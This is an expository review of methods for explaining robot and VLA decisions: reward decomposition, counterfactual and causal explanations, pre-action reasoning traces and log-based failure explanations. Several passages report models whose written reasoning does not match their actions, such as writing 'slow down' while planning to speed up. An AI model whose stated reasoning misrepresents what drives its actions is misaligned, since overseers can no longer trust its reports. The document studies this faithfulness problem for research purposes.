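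Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over possible outcomes. The robot learns these values by trial and error. If an action earns a reward of 1, the best next action has a value of 5 and γ is 0.9, training moves the action's value towards 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The robot picks the action with the highest value. Researchers can also use the values to find situations where the choice of action matters a lot, which make good examples to show people.

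Suppose the kitchen arm has learned in this way and has to get around a kettle to reach the mug. Going left has a value of 4.5 and going right 2.7. From these values, the owner can tell that going left scored higher, but not why going right scored lower.

### Splitting the value into named parts

Reward decomposition supplies the missing reasons. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named parts before training starts, and the robot learns a separate action value for each part. The total is their sum:

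$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

This holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also gives each part a weight, so a designer can check how the same policy would score if collisions counted twice as much, without relearning the parts.

For the kitchen arm, the parts might be progress towards the mug, collision risk and time:

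| Part | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Collision risk | −1.0 | −4.0 | +3.0 |
| Time | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.7 | +1.8 |

The last column is the contrastive explanation. The arm went left because the expected collision penalty was much lower there, even though going right was expected to make more progress and take less time.

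A reward with ten parts would produce a long list of reasons, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set that is enough to explain the choice. They add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, then collect its advantages, largest first, until these exceed that total. The disadvantages of going left add up to 1.2 and its lower collision risk is worth 3.0, so that advantage is enough by itself.

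They also look for the fewest disadvantages that make all of the chosen advantages necessary. Suppose another action has advantages of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3 and disadvantages of 2.2 and 0.4. The two largest advantages total 3.5, which is enough to outweigh the combined disadvantages of 2.6, while the largest alone is not. Both are needed to outweigh even the 2.2, because without the 1.5 only 2.0 would be left. The display can therefore show 2.0 and 1.5 in favour and 2.2 against, and leave out the 0.3 and 0.4.

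### Wrong values, faithfully reported

If the robot does choose the action with the highest sum, the parts of that sum are a built-in explanation of the choice, though they can still be wrong about what will happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older method that learns each part separately, as if the agent would later do whatever was best for that part alone. In a small grid world with gold bars and a treasure that ends the game, the agent stopped just below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its value for treasure was about right, but its value for gold was based on collecting gold later, which the agent never did. The values still correctly showed why the agent chose to walk into the wall.

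The researchers' own method updates every part using the next action that is best overall. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values when the agent stores a separate value for every situation and action. Neural networks, which large problems require, have no such guarantee.

Engineers can use the parts of an agent's predicted reward to find faults that a single total would hide. In a simulated moon lander, researchers found that the crash penalty had almost no influence on an agent that landed well, even when it was close to the ground. Its choices depended almost entirely on extra rewards that its designers had added to guide learning, for low speed and for being near the landing pad. In another agent, some parts that could only be penalties had large positive values, which the researchers traced to a numerical problem in training.

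### A simulated arm that leaves the bowl

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has the closest example to the mug and the bowl, a simulated arm with a suction cup that was trained to pick up cubes and leave bowls. Picking up a cube earned a reward of 1 for shape, and picking up a bowl earned 0. Either also earned up to 1 for colour, depending on the colour's place in the rainbow. One network gave each pixel of an overhead image a value for colour, another gave it a value for shape, and the arm reached for the pixel with the highest sum. Each action was a whole pick-up rather than a small movement, because a small movement to the left could be the start of reaching for any of several objects.

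In one scene, a purple bowl had the highest value for colour but the arm took a blue cube, and the separate values for each feature showed that shape had decided the choice. Splitting the reward did not harm performance. The arm chose correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a version trained on the total reward.

Another of their examples shows that the parts can be hard to interpret. The arm preferred a blue cube to a red one because of its colour, which scored 0.557 against 0.017. The blue cube scored lower for shape, 0.516 against 0.745, although both were cubes and would have earned the same shape reward. The blue cube may have been harder to grasp, or the estimate may have been wrong. Lu and colleagues accept that the explanations are only as reliable as the learned values.

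This work and that of Juozapaitis and colleagues used only simulations. Iucci (2021) applied reward decomposition to a module that reduces risk when robots work beside people.

The main obstacle is that most robots have no suitable reward. As Lu and colleagues point out, the reward in most robot tasks only records success or failure, and a policy trained purely by imitation has no reward at all. An engineer could train a second network to estimate action values for a VLA, but those estimates would give only an after-the-fact explanation.

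Even with a good reward, the parts might not show why the arm took the bowl. If the bowl scored highly on a part named "matches the instruction", the owner could rule out a deliberate trade-off against another goal. But the network might have mistaken the bowl for a mug, or learned to score the bowl highly whatever the instruction was.

### Simulating the alternative

Another way to answer "Why not go right?" is to simulate going right. *TalkToAgent* (2025) does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It can hold the alternative action for a chosen period, then compare the named rewards from that run with those from the original run.

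*WhatIf* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms after a failure. It estimates the physical conditions that would account for the failed attempt, which might include how slippery the mug was, and simulates other actions under those conditions. It then calculates how much better the best alternative would have done on average. The choice of action was at fault if the difference is more than zero, while a difference of zero means that no action would have helped. Both conclusions depend on the simulator, since a simulated mug that is easier to grip than the real one would make the arm's choice look worse than it was.

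### The smallest change in the situation

A counterfactual explanation keeps the policy the same and changes the situation. For example, the arm might report that it would have gone right if the kettle had been 4 cm farther back. *STACHE* (2025) defines the best such explanation as the nearest situation in which the policy acts differently:

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s'\,:\,\pi(s') \neq \pi(s_0)} d(s', s_0)$$

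Here *s*₀ is the actual situation and *d* measures how far apart two situations are. To find *s*\*, a program can try every situation one small step away, then every situation two steps away, and so on until the action changes. With steps of 1 cm, if moving the mug changes the action after two steps and moving the kettle changes it after four, the explanation is about the mug. *STACHE* also reports the surrounding situations in which the action stays the same, which gives some idea of how close the decision was.

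This method needs only a policy that can be run many times, so it also works for policies trained by imitation. Even so, Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining reinforcement learning.

Somebody has to decide what counts as near, such as whether moving the kettle by 1 cm is a smaller change than turning the mug's handle around, and a different choice can produce a different explanation. The nearest situation may also be physically impossible, for instance with the mug partly inside the kettle. With camera images, the nearest image may differ from the original only by faint noise of the kind that makes gradient maps look like speckle.

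Engineers may prefer to know the smallest change to the policy that would achieve a chosen level of performance, and *BXRL* (2026) describes a method that searches for this change. For a simulated car that crashes too often, the result might be that the car should slow down instead of speeding up when another vehicle is close ahead, and otherwise drive as before.

### Causal models of a robot's decision

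Changing one fact about a situation usually changes others. If a person had been standing farther from a robot, the robot would also have rated that person as less interested in it. A causal model represents such effects with a graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and a rule for computing each variable from those that point to it. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, a program sets that variable to the new value instead of applying its rule, then recomputes everything that depends on it.

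In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), Marfil, Bustos and Bandera review such work using a three-step ladder: noticing regularities, predicting the effects of an action, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They think today's robots do only the first step well.

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà put a causal model on a real ARI robot and left it in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours over four days. The robot tried to start conversations with people who walked past. A neural network detected each person's pose, and the software used it to calculate their distance, whether they and the robot were looking at each other, and an engagement score based on both. The robot multiplied engagement by the network's confidence in the pose and greeted the person with the highest result. If nobody scored high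 enough, it made a general greeting.

Suppose person A has a confidence of 0.9 and an engagement of 0.6, which multiply to 0.54, while person B has 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.40. The program lowers A's engagement step by step and recomputes the decision. When A's engagement drops below about 0.44, A's result falls below 0.40 and the robot would greet B instead, so A's engagement is a reason the robot greets A. The program does the same with distance, which affects the decision through the engagement score.

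Ninety-two visitors then predicted what the robot would do if another person were present. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. Visitors who had seen only a description of the robot's decision averaged 0.06, and those who also saw a reason averaged 0.23. Those who saw the reason and a sentence about what the robot would otherwise have done averaged 0.03.

Love and colleagues conclude that reasons help and that the extra sentence cancels the benefit, perhaps because it is too much to take in. Both differences were significant in their regression, but the averages are less convincing. Individual scores varied so much that, with about 30 people per group, a gap like the one between 0.06 and 0.23 would appear nearly half the time even if reasons had no effect. The study is better evidence that a robot can produce such explanations live than that the explanations help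 people.

### Longer sequences of decisions

The greeting robot explained one decision at a time. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), Love and colleagues extended the method to behaviour trees, hand-built programs that run checks and actions in a fixed order that branches on whether each one succeeds. Their software builds most of the causal model from the tree itself, and a designer specifies how facts about the world affect each other. The software also keeps a log, so it can find causes several steps before the decision.

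When someone asks "Why A and not B?", the program restores the logged situation and changes one variable at a time to see whether B results. If no single change works, it tries changing two at once. This could reveal that either the mug or its coaster is enough to trigger a movement, provided the model includes both. In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ended the session because it had rated the user's frustration at 0.8. It would have repeated the sequence if the rating had been 0.7 or lower.

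To test the method, the researchers changed one variable at the start of a simulated run, waited for the behaviour to differ, and asked for an explanation. The changed variable was among the reasons in all 687 cases with random trees and all 196 with the memory exercise. This is a good check on the search, but the program had a correct model of the simulation, and nobody has such a model of a real kitchen. The researchers show that an arrow missing from the model can hide a true cause. The method also assumes that the same situation always produces the same decision, whereas a VLA such as π0.5 starts each plan from random noise. In the memory exercise, the method returned almost ten explanations on average, and sometimes 37.

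Two language models that received the same information included the changed variable in only 6% to 53% of their explanations. Both were small enough to run on one desktop computer, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

### What the graph leaves out

In *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (2026), Love and colleagues report that the greeting robot has interacted with the public, but the version for longer sequences has run only in simulation. For a home assistance robot, they had a language model choose which explanation program should answer each question, and it chose correctly 99.4% of the time. They also reviewed how other researchers measure people's understanding of robots, and found no test outside controlled conditions except their own.

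They have yet to deal with uncertainty, but one of their proposals is to word explanations as beliefs, such as "I thought you were frustrated", so that a user can notice when the robot is mistaken. This would help with a weakness of all such graphs, which contain only the variables their designers included. The greeting robot's graph starts with the pose detector's output. If the detector mistook a coat on a stand for a person, the robot could explain that it greeted the coat because the coat was close, but not why the detector made that mistake.

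The greeting robot was also easier to explain than a VLA because people had written its decision rules. A VLA has no variable for "mug found" to put in a graph, so an engineer would first have to add one, for example with a concept bottleneck or a probe.

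## Reasoning written before the robot acts

Some newer VLAs write a readable reasoning trace after receiving the camera image and before moving. The kitchen arm, for example, might write "The mug is left of the bowl, so move left and grasp it." Unlike an account given afterwards, this text is an input to the network when it computes the movement. But the network may not use it, so the trace may not explain the movement.

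### How an action can bypass the text

With *o* for the observation and instruction, *z* for the trace and *a* for the action, such a model computes

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Reading from the right, the model first writes a trace based on the observation, then chooses an action based on both the trace and the observation. Because the second step also receives the camera image, the network can compute the movement from the image without using the text.

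Suppose two robot arms are told to fetch a mug. Each writes "take the mug" in 95% of runs and "take the bowl" in the rest. After writing "take the mug", both reach for the mug 90% of the time. After writing "take the bowl", the first arm ignores its text and still reaches for the mug 90% of the time, while the second does so only 5% of the time. Overall, the first arm reaches for the mug in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 90% of runs, and the second in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 86%. An owner watching the arms would struggle to tell them apart, but an engineer could do so in a few runs by changing "mug" to "bowl" in the text.

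### Where the reasoning comes from

The idea came from language models, which answer hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write a plan, the current subtask, a direction such as "move left", and then the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image before it output an action. Success rose by 28 percentage points on tasks with new objects, scenes and instructions. The robot also became slower because it had to produce about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) per step instead of 7.

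Robot demonstrations don't include reasons for the movements, so the researchers used other models to add them. An object detector located the objects, and a program calculated the direction of movement from the robot's recorded motion over the next four time steps. Gemini, Google's language model, used the instruction, a scene description and the movements to write the plan and a short explanation of each step. The explanations in the training data are therefore Gemini's guesses about why a person moved the robot as they did, and where a guess is wrong, the robot learns to write the wrong reason.

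Current systems also write their reasoning before they act. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, writes a new reasoning trace before each set of ten movements. Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chipmaker Nvidia, writes a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane" and then plans a path. The network that plans the path uses both the sentence and the camera images, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

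### Higher success with the text switched off

A rise in success like OpenVLA's could have causes other than the robot using its reasoning, and Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested some of them in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They trained a VLA on examples with reasoning but left the reasoning out of some of them, so the finished robot could act without writing anything. With the text switched off, it succeeded about 90% of the time on 90 simulated tasks from LIBERO, as did a robot that wrote out its reasoning in full. Both did clearly better than a VLA trained without reasoning. Adding meaningless tokens to give the network more time to compute didn't help.

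Much of the benefit therefore came from training. A network that has to write where the mug is learns to represent its location, and it can use that knowledge even when it later writes nothing. On a real arm, writing out the reasoning seemed to help further, and the robot that did so performed best. Robots that had trained on reasoning but didn't write it out still beat the ordinary VLA.

Newer results show larger gains. *A Reasoning Recipe for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes ARC, a method that adds reasoning to about 75,000 existing demonstrations. Each piece of reasoning covers the current state, the next action, why that action is appropriate, what it should achieve and what to avoid. On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, the success rate rose from 28.0% to 45.3% for π0.5 and from 36.8% to 48.8% for another model. On real robots, π0.5's success rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%.

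These gains show that reasoning helps, but not that the text explains the robot's choice. In ARC, a separate vision-language model writes the traces while the robot works, so the text resembles a detailed, frequently updated instruction. If the trace tells the arm to take the blue mug because the white one is cracked, the words "take the blue mug" may be enough to produce the action without the mention of the crack. To test whether the reason matters, an engineer would have to change it and leave the named action alone. The display can also mislead a viewer about which trace goes with which action. In the paper's example, the text changes about once a second and each batch of actions lasts a second, so a new trace may appear while the arm is still carrying out actions chosen under the previous one.

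### What faithful reasoning would require

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance whether or not it is faithful. Their driving model writes a trace in which it describes the scene, justifies the next manoeuvre, and then gives a pair of labels such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs a path.

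They define faithfulness by what happens when an experimenter overwrites one of these steps:

$$p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\big]$$

On the left, "do" means the experimenter replaces step *k* with a different text, *z′*, while the observation and the earlier steps stay the same. On the right, the model writes any remaining steps from the new text, and the path depends only on the last step, *z*<sub>K</sub>. The observation doesn't appear on the right, so the image must affect the path only through the text. For example, if the experimenter replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right even if the image favours going straight.

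Taken literally, this rule is too strict for a useful car. The last step contains only two labels, and they don't describe the curve of the road, which the car's path also has to fit. Under a more workable rule, the image could determine how sharply the car turns, but not whether it turns.

Because such experiments are impractical to run throughout training, Foutter and colleagues use five checks that don't require changing the text:

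- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The justification follows from the scene description.
- The labels follow from the justification.
- The path carries out the labels.
- The path carries out the justification.

The last check catches cases where the justification and the path contradict each other but the label is vague enough to fit both. Each of the five checks scores 1 or 0, and the trace's score is their product, so a trace that fails any check counts as inconsistent.

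Foutter and colleagues argue that a faithful trace must pass all five. If each step produced the next, the steps should fit together, so a mismatch suggests that something outside the text influenced the result. But passing doesn't prove that a trace is faithful, because a network could compute its path directly from the image and also write a sensible text that happens to match. The first of the two kitchen arms does this whenever it writes "take the mug" and reaches for the mug.

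### Training a car to write consistent reasoning

Engineers usually train reasoning models to produce good actions and hope that the reasoning improves as well. To see whether it does, Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The path's sideways error fell most reliably when the later version's reasoning was better. But it also tended to fall when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and even when the earlier version's reasoning was better. The samples were split into six groups, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. They suggest that the path can improve without the written reasoning improving, but don't establish that the model chooses its path without using that reasoning.

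The researchers then built Pinocchio, a critic that estimates whether a trace passes each check. They had Gemini label 40,000 traces, including some with deliberate errors, and trained Pinocchio, a smaller model, to reproduce those labels. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then used Pinocchio's estimates as part of the reward for a driving model trained on about 100,000 American scenes. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

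| Training | Average error of the path | Description matches image | Path matches justification | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for agreeing with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward for an accurate path and for passing Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

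The share of fully consistent traces rose from 27.7% to 61.4%, but only part of that gain came from Pinocchio. Training for accuracy alone raised the share to 43.4%. Adding the critic raised it by another 18 percentage points but increased average error by about 15 cm. Rewarding agreement with reference reasoning instead gave a share only about 4 points lower than Pinocchio's. Gemini also graded these results, which favours a model trained to satisfy a critic that had learned from Gemini. The best model still failed at least one check in nearly four out of ten traces.

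Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire, an oncoming car or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes, and Gemini judged the models' responses. The reasoning and path were both correct, and the reasoning accounted for the path, in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes) for the Pinocchio-trained model and 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance.

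The separate scores are more informative. The Pinocchio-trained model planned a path that responded correctly to the hazard in 21 of the scenes (31.8%). In about 16 of these, its text didn't properly account for the response. Some of these paths may have suited the hazard by luck, but the model probably produced others from the image without using the text.

One of the painted scenes had a cyclist in the road. The model trained only for accuracy wrote that it needed to slow down, then planned a path that sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without braking. The Pinocchio-trained model wrote that it would brake and planned to do so. No car drove these paths, but a passenger reading the first model's text would have expected the car to brake while it accelerated.

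### Changing the text to see whether the path changes

Nguyen and colleagues, of Uber AV Labs, found that a model's text and actions can agree closely even when the text's meaning has no effect on the actions. In simulated driving, they compared Alpamayo with ORION, a model that writes answers to three rounds of questions before planning a path. ORION's written intentions matched its changes of speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo-1.5, the match fell as low as 13% when the model approached a stopped car.

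They then replaced ORION's text on an empty road with one it had once written while braking, and the distance it planned to cover in three seconds shrank by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a string that repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. An instruction to accelerate made ORION brake. ORION responds to its text but not to what the words mean, so its text and actions probably agree because both depend on the same image.

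The claim that faithful traces must pass consistency checks also assumes that the network uses words with their ordinary meanings, as this result shows. A network could base every decision on its text but treat the words as arbitrary signals, in which case the text would cause the action and still fail the checks.

Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to what the text meant. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, Alpamayo drove 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. With text stating that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. The simulator's images differ from the real footage that Alpamayo learned from, which probably made it rely more on text than it would on a real road.

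Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested Alpamayo on recordings of real driving. Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

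Here *D* is the average distance between two planned paths. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", gave a Δ of 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, about five times as much. The researchers conclude that text and action are weakly coupled, though removing all vision is an extreme comparison. For AutoVLA, another driving model, deleting the text had a larger effect than changing its content.

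They also compared the direction in each model's text with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's text and path agreed in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's agreed in only 71 of 155, about what chance would give. This comparison may understate Alpamayo's agreement, because its sentences often describe small nudges. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started, though this can't explain mismatches on straight roads.

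In a separate test, Manalu and colleagues erased objects from the images that the models had cited as reasons, such as a stopped truck. The new text never mentioned the erased object, so the reasoning responded to the image. The path sometimes didn't follow the new text, but the researchers don't report how often.

### Correcting a robot's reasoning

If a robot acts on its written reasoning, a supervisor could prevent mistakes by correcting that reasoning. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates how likely an unfinished reasoning trace is to turn out correct. When the estimate is low, the monitor steers the model towards better words. An AI judge rated 90.0% of Alpamayo-1.5's traces correct with this steering, up from 75.9% without it.

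The corrections could change what the car did. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it should accelerate because the light for straight-ahead traffic was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With corrected text, the car slowed towards a stop. In 300 simulated clips that the uncorrected model had handled badly, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Across all 888 clips, however, collisions fell only from about 144 to 136, which means they rose slightly in the other, easier clips.

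Corrections to DeepThinkVLA's reasoning made little difference to its success. Karnik and colleagues ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different texts in place of its own:

| Text given to the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Corrected reasoning | 89% |
| Reasoning with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

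None of these differences from the robot's own reasoning is statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. In a larger set of runs, when DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Some of the stillness is reasonable, since an arm has to reach a mug before it can close its fingers. But when it wrote that it would release something, its fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened, which the time needed to reach an object doesn't explain.

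DeepThinkVLA does sometimes use its written reasoning. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that when its instruction named the wrong object, reasoning that named the right one restored 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points of success it had lost. In Karnik and colleagues' episodes, the instruction was correct, so the robot didn't need the reasoning to identify its target. As with the mug and the coaster, changing one cue may have no effect when another is enough. An engineer who wants to know whether the kitchen arm uses its reasoning should therefore also test it in situations where the image and instruction leave the choice open.

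### Checking the action against the plan

Another approach is to check the robot's movements against its written plan before it carries them out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method for a VLA that writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the soup". The robot generates up to ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written subtask, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

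This helps when the plan is right and the movements are wrong, which was the usual problem in the tests. On familiar long tasks, the written plans were always correct with the smallest training set, and SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. With a changed camera view and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, the highest rate among the four methods compared. But the tests were in simulation, where SEAL could try each sequence in a copy of the same simulated world. In a real kitchen, it would need a learned model of what happens when the arm pushes a mug, and that model's mistakes would carry over into the check. SEAL also can't help if all ten candidate sequences are bad.

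Wu and colleagues call the match between plan and outcome "faithfulness", a narrower meaning than Foutter and colleagues give the word. In SEAL, the text does influence the action, because the plan determines which candidate passes. But SEAL doesn't test whether the plan is good or show why the robot wrote it. If the owner asks for the mug and the robot writes "pick up the bowl", SEAL will help it pick up the bowl.

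### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some researchers think text is the wrong medium for a robot's reasoning. A sentence such as "pick up the mug" stays the same through many small movements, and words describe exact positions and speeds poorly. The model in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* instead produces hidden vectors, lists of numbers that it never turns into words, and uses them to plan its movements. The paper cites at least five other recent systems that reason in hidden states.

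The approach seems to help with some of the hardest tests for VLAs. On LIBERO-PRO, average success rose from 26.8% for π0.5 to 39.3% when objects were moved, and from 24.8% to 37.1% when tasks were changed. On two real robots, the average subtask success rate was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5.

The paper calls this reasoning "verifiable" in an unusual sense. During training, a second copy of the model must predict the right movements from the first copy's vectors. This tests whether the vectors are useful to another network, not whether a person can check them. The second copy is also a running average of the first, so the test is hardly independent.

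If the kitchen arm reasoned this way and took the bowl, its display would have no sentence to show. An engineer could train a probe to look for the mug's position in the vectors, or inject vectors from a run in which the arm took the mug and see whether the arm changed what it did. The owner could not question the arm's reasoning before it moved.

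## Accounts the robot gives afterwards

After the arm has put the bowl on the shelf, its owner can ask, "Why did you do that?" Most recent systems use a language model to answer from the robot's log, a time-stamped record of its sensor readings, commands and errors. Software first condenses the log and selects the entries relevant to the question, then the language model turns them into a sentence or two. The quality of this after-the-fact explanation depends on the log, the selection and what the language model adds.

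### Sending the question to the right component

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a TIAGo robot that helps in a home. The robot has a planner, which turns a request into a sequence of skills, and four skill modules: driving between rooms, speaking, asking people for help, and recommending a pizza. Each of these five components has its own explainer.

| Component | How its explainer works |
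|---|---|
| Planner | A language model receives the request, the plan, any errors and the status of each skill |
| Driving | A language model reads the navigation log, minus repetitive lines, alongside examples of faults the log can reveal |
| Asking for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speaking | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time |
| Pizza | A program ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

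Suppose the owner asks for a coffee from the kitchen, but the robot doesn't move because it is still on its charger. The owner asks, "Why didn't you bring it?" HEXAR looks up the latest plan and checks whether the plan was invalid or a skill failed. If driving failed, the question goes to the driving explainer, with the task, the list of skills and the period to look at. If nothing failed, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the wording of the question. In the coffee example, the driving explainer finds the cause in the navigation log and answers that charging disables autonomous navigation.

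Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same logs and settings, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the answers. They staged 20 situations on the real robot, each with three versions of the task and three questions per version, which gave 180 answers per system.

| | HEXAR | Single explainer | All five, merged |
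|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The merged version usually identified the cause but then added something untrue, an error that HEXAR's selection step guards against. For the robot on its charger, it correctly identified charging as the cause but added a false claim that the plan was also wrong. The planner's explainer often reported faults when the plan was fine, and merging carried them into the final answer.

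The comparison probably overstates HEXAR's advantage, because its designers knew which faults to expect. For example, HEXAR's speech explainer can report only timeouts, and timeouts were the only speech fault in the test. The single explainer also did about as well as HEXAR on most components and fell behind mainly on asking for help, where HEXAR had a causal model built for the purpose. All the systems used a language model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, which is small enough to run on a home computer, and a larger model might handle long logs better. The scoring looks more reliable, because three co-authors labelled the answers without being told which system had produced them and disagreed on only about 1%.

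HEXAR chose the wrong explainer once. Someone asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room. The planner had left out that trip, but HEXAR sent the question to the driving explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information to answer. That reply was still useful, because the owner could at least learn from it that the cause lay elsewhere.

### Explaining a failure from a summary

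HEXAR can look up reports of whether a skill failed. A robot without such reports has to work out from its sensors what went wrong. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), the best-known system for this, condenses a run into three levels of text. At the lowest level, an object detector and a depth camera are used to list the objects and how they relate, such as "pot inside sink", and a sound classifier adds events such as "something drops". The middle level keeps only the moments when the list changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan. The top level keeps only the ends of the steps.

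A language model then goes through the steps in order and labels each one a success or a failure. In one run, a robot was supposed to boil water. At 0:44 it tried to put a pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. The program gave the language model the middle-level summary up to that point, which included a sound of something dropping at 0:36, and the model's explanation was that the robot had dropped the pot on the way. If every step succeeds but the task still fails, the program instead prompts the model to identify what was wrong with the plan.

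The step-by-step questions help prevent explanations that only restate the symptom. Without them, the explanation might be only that there was no egg in the gripper, leaving out that the fridge had been closed. For failures in carrying out a plan, human judges accepted 88.4% of REFLECT's explanations in simulation, against 46.5% without the questions. When a language model received the explanations, its corrective plan completed the task 79.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% without them.

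In simulation, though, REFLECT received the correct identity and state of every object. In a physical toy kitchen, where it had to detect them, the share of accepted explanations fell to 68.8%, and to 50.0% without sound. These percentages imply only 16 robot failures, so using sound added three accepted explanations.

Liu and colleagues collected the real runs by having a person steer the arm, so each movement was made for that person's reasons, which REFLECT had no access to. REFLECT could still be right that the arm dropped the pot, because identifying the drop doesn't require knowing those reasons. If the kitchen arm took the bowl instead of the mug, REFLECT would detect that the step "pick up the mug" had failed and that the gripper held a bowl. It would have no further evidence about why the arm took the bowl unless an earlier event, such as the mug falling off the table, explained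 the mistake.

Liu and colleagues also say that REFLECT is weaker on failures of fine motor control, because its summary contains objects and relations but little about movement. RONAR, presented in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), is among the later systems designed to fill this gap. It narrates a run as it unfolds and includes readings from the robot's base and joints. The paper's experiments use REFLECT as a baseline, but without sound, one of REFLECT's strengths, because the robot had no microphone.

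*ProTracer* (2026) describes a method that turns joint and gripper readings into sentences and gives them to a vision-language model along with the camera images. The method also looks for the earliest moment when the run was no longer on any path to success, to avoid mistaking the moment the failure became visible for its cause. If a mug slips out of the gripper, the fault may be a poor grip several seconds earlier, which can show up in the finger positions but not in a list of objects.

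Another objection is that turning images into words discards too much. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) argues that symbols and code can lose the fine visual detail needed to spot subtle failures, and trains a model to judge the images directly. That may well catch more failures, but a person can read a written summary and see whether a wrong explanation came from a missed object or from bad reasoning about objects the system had found.

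### Taking the facts from a knowledge base

A language model can add a false fact even when its summary is correct. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by using the model only to reword facts from an ontology. An ontology is a formal knowledge base that defines the kinds of things that exist and the relations that can hold between them.

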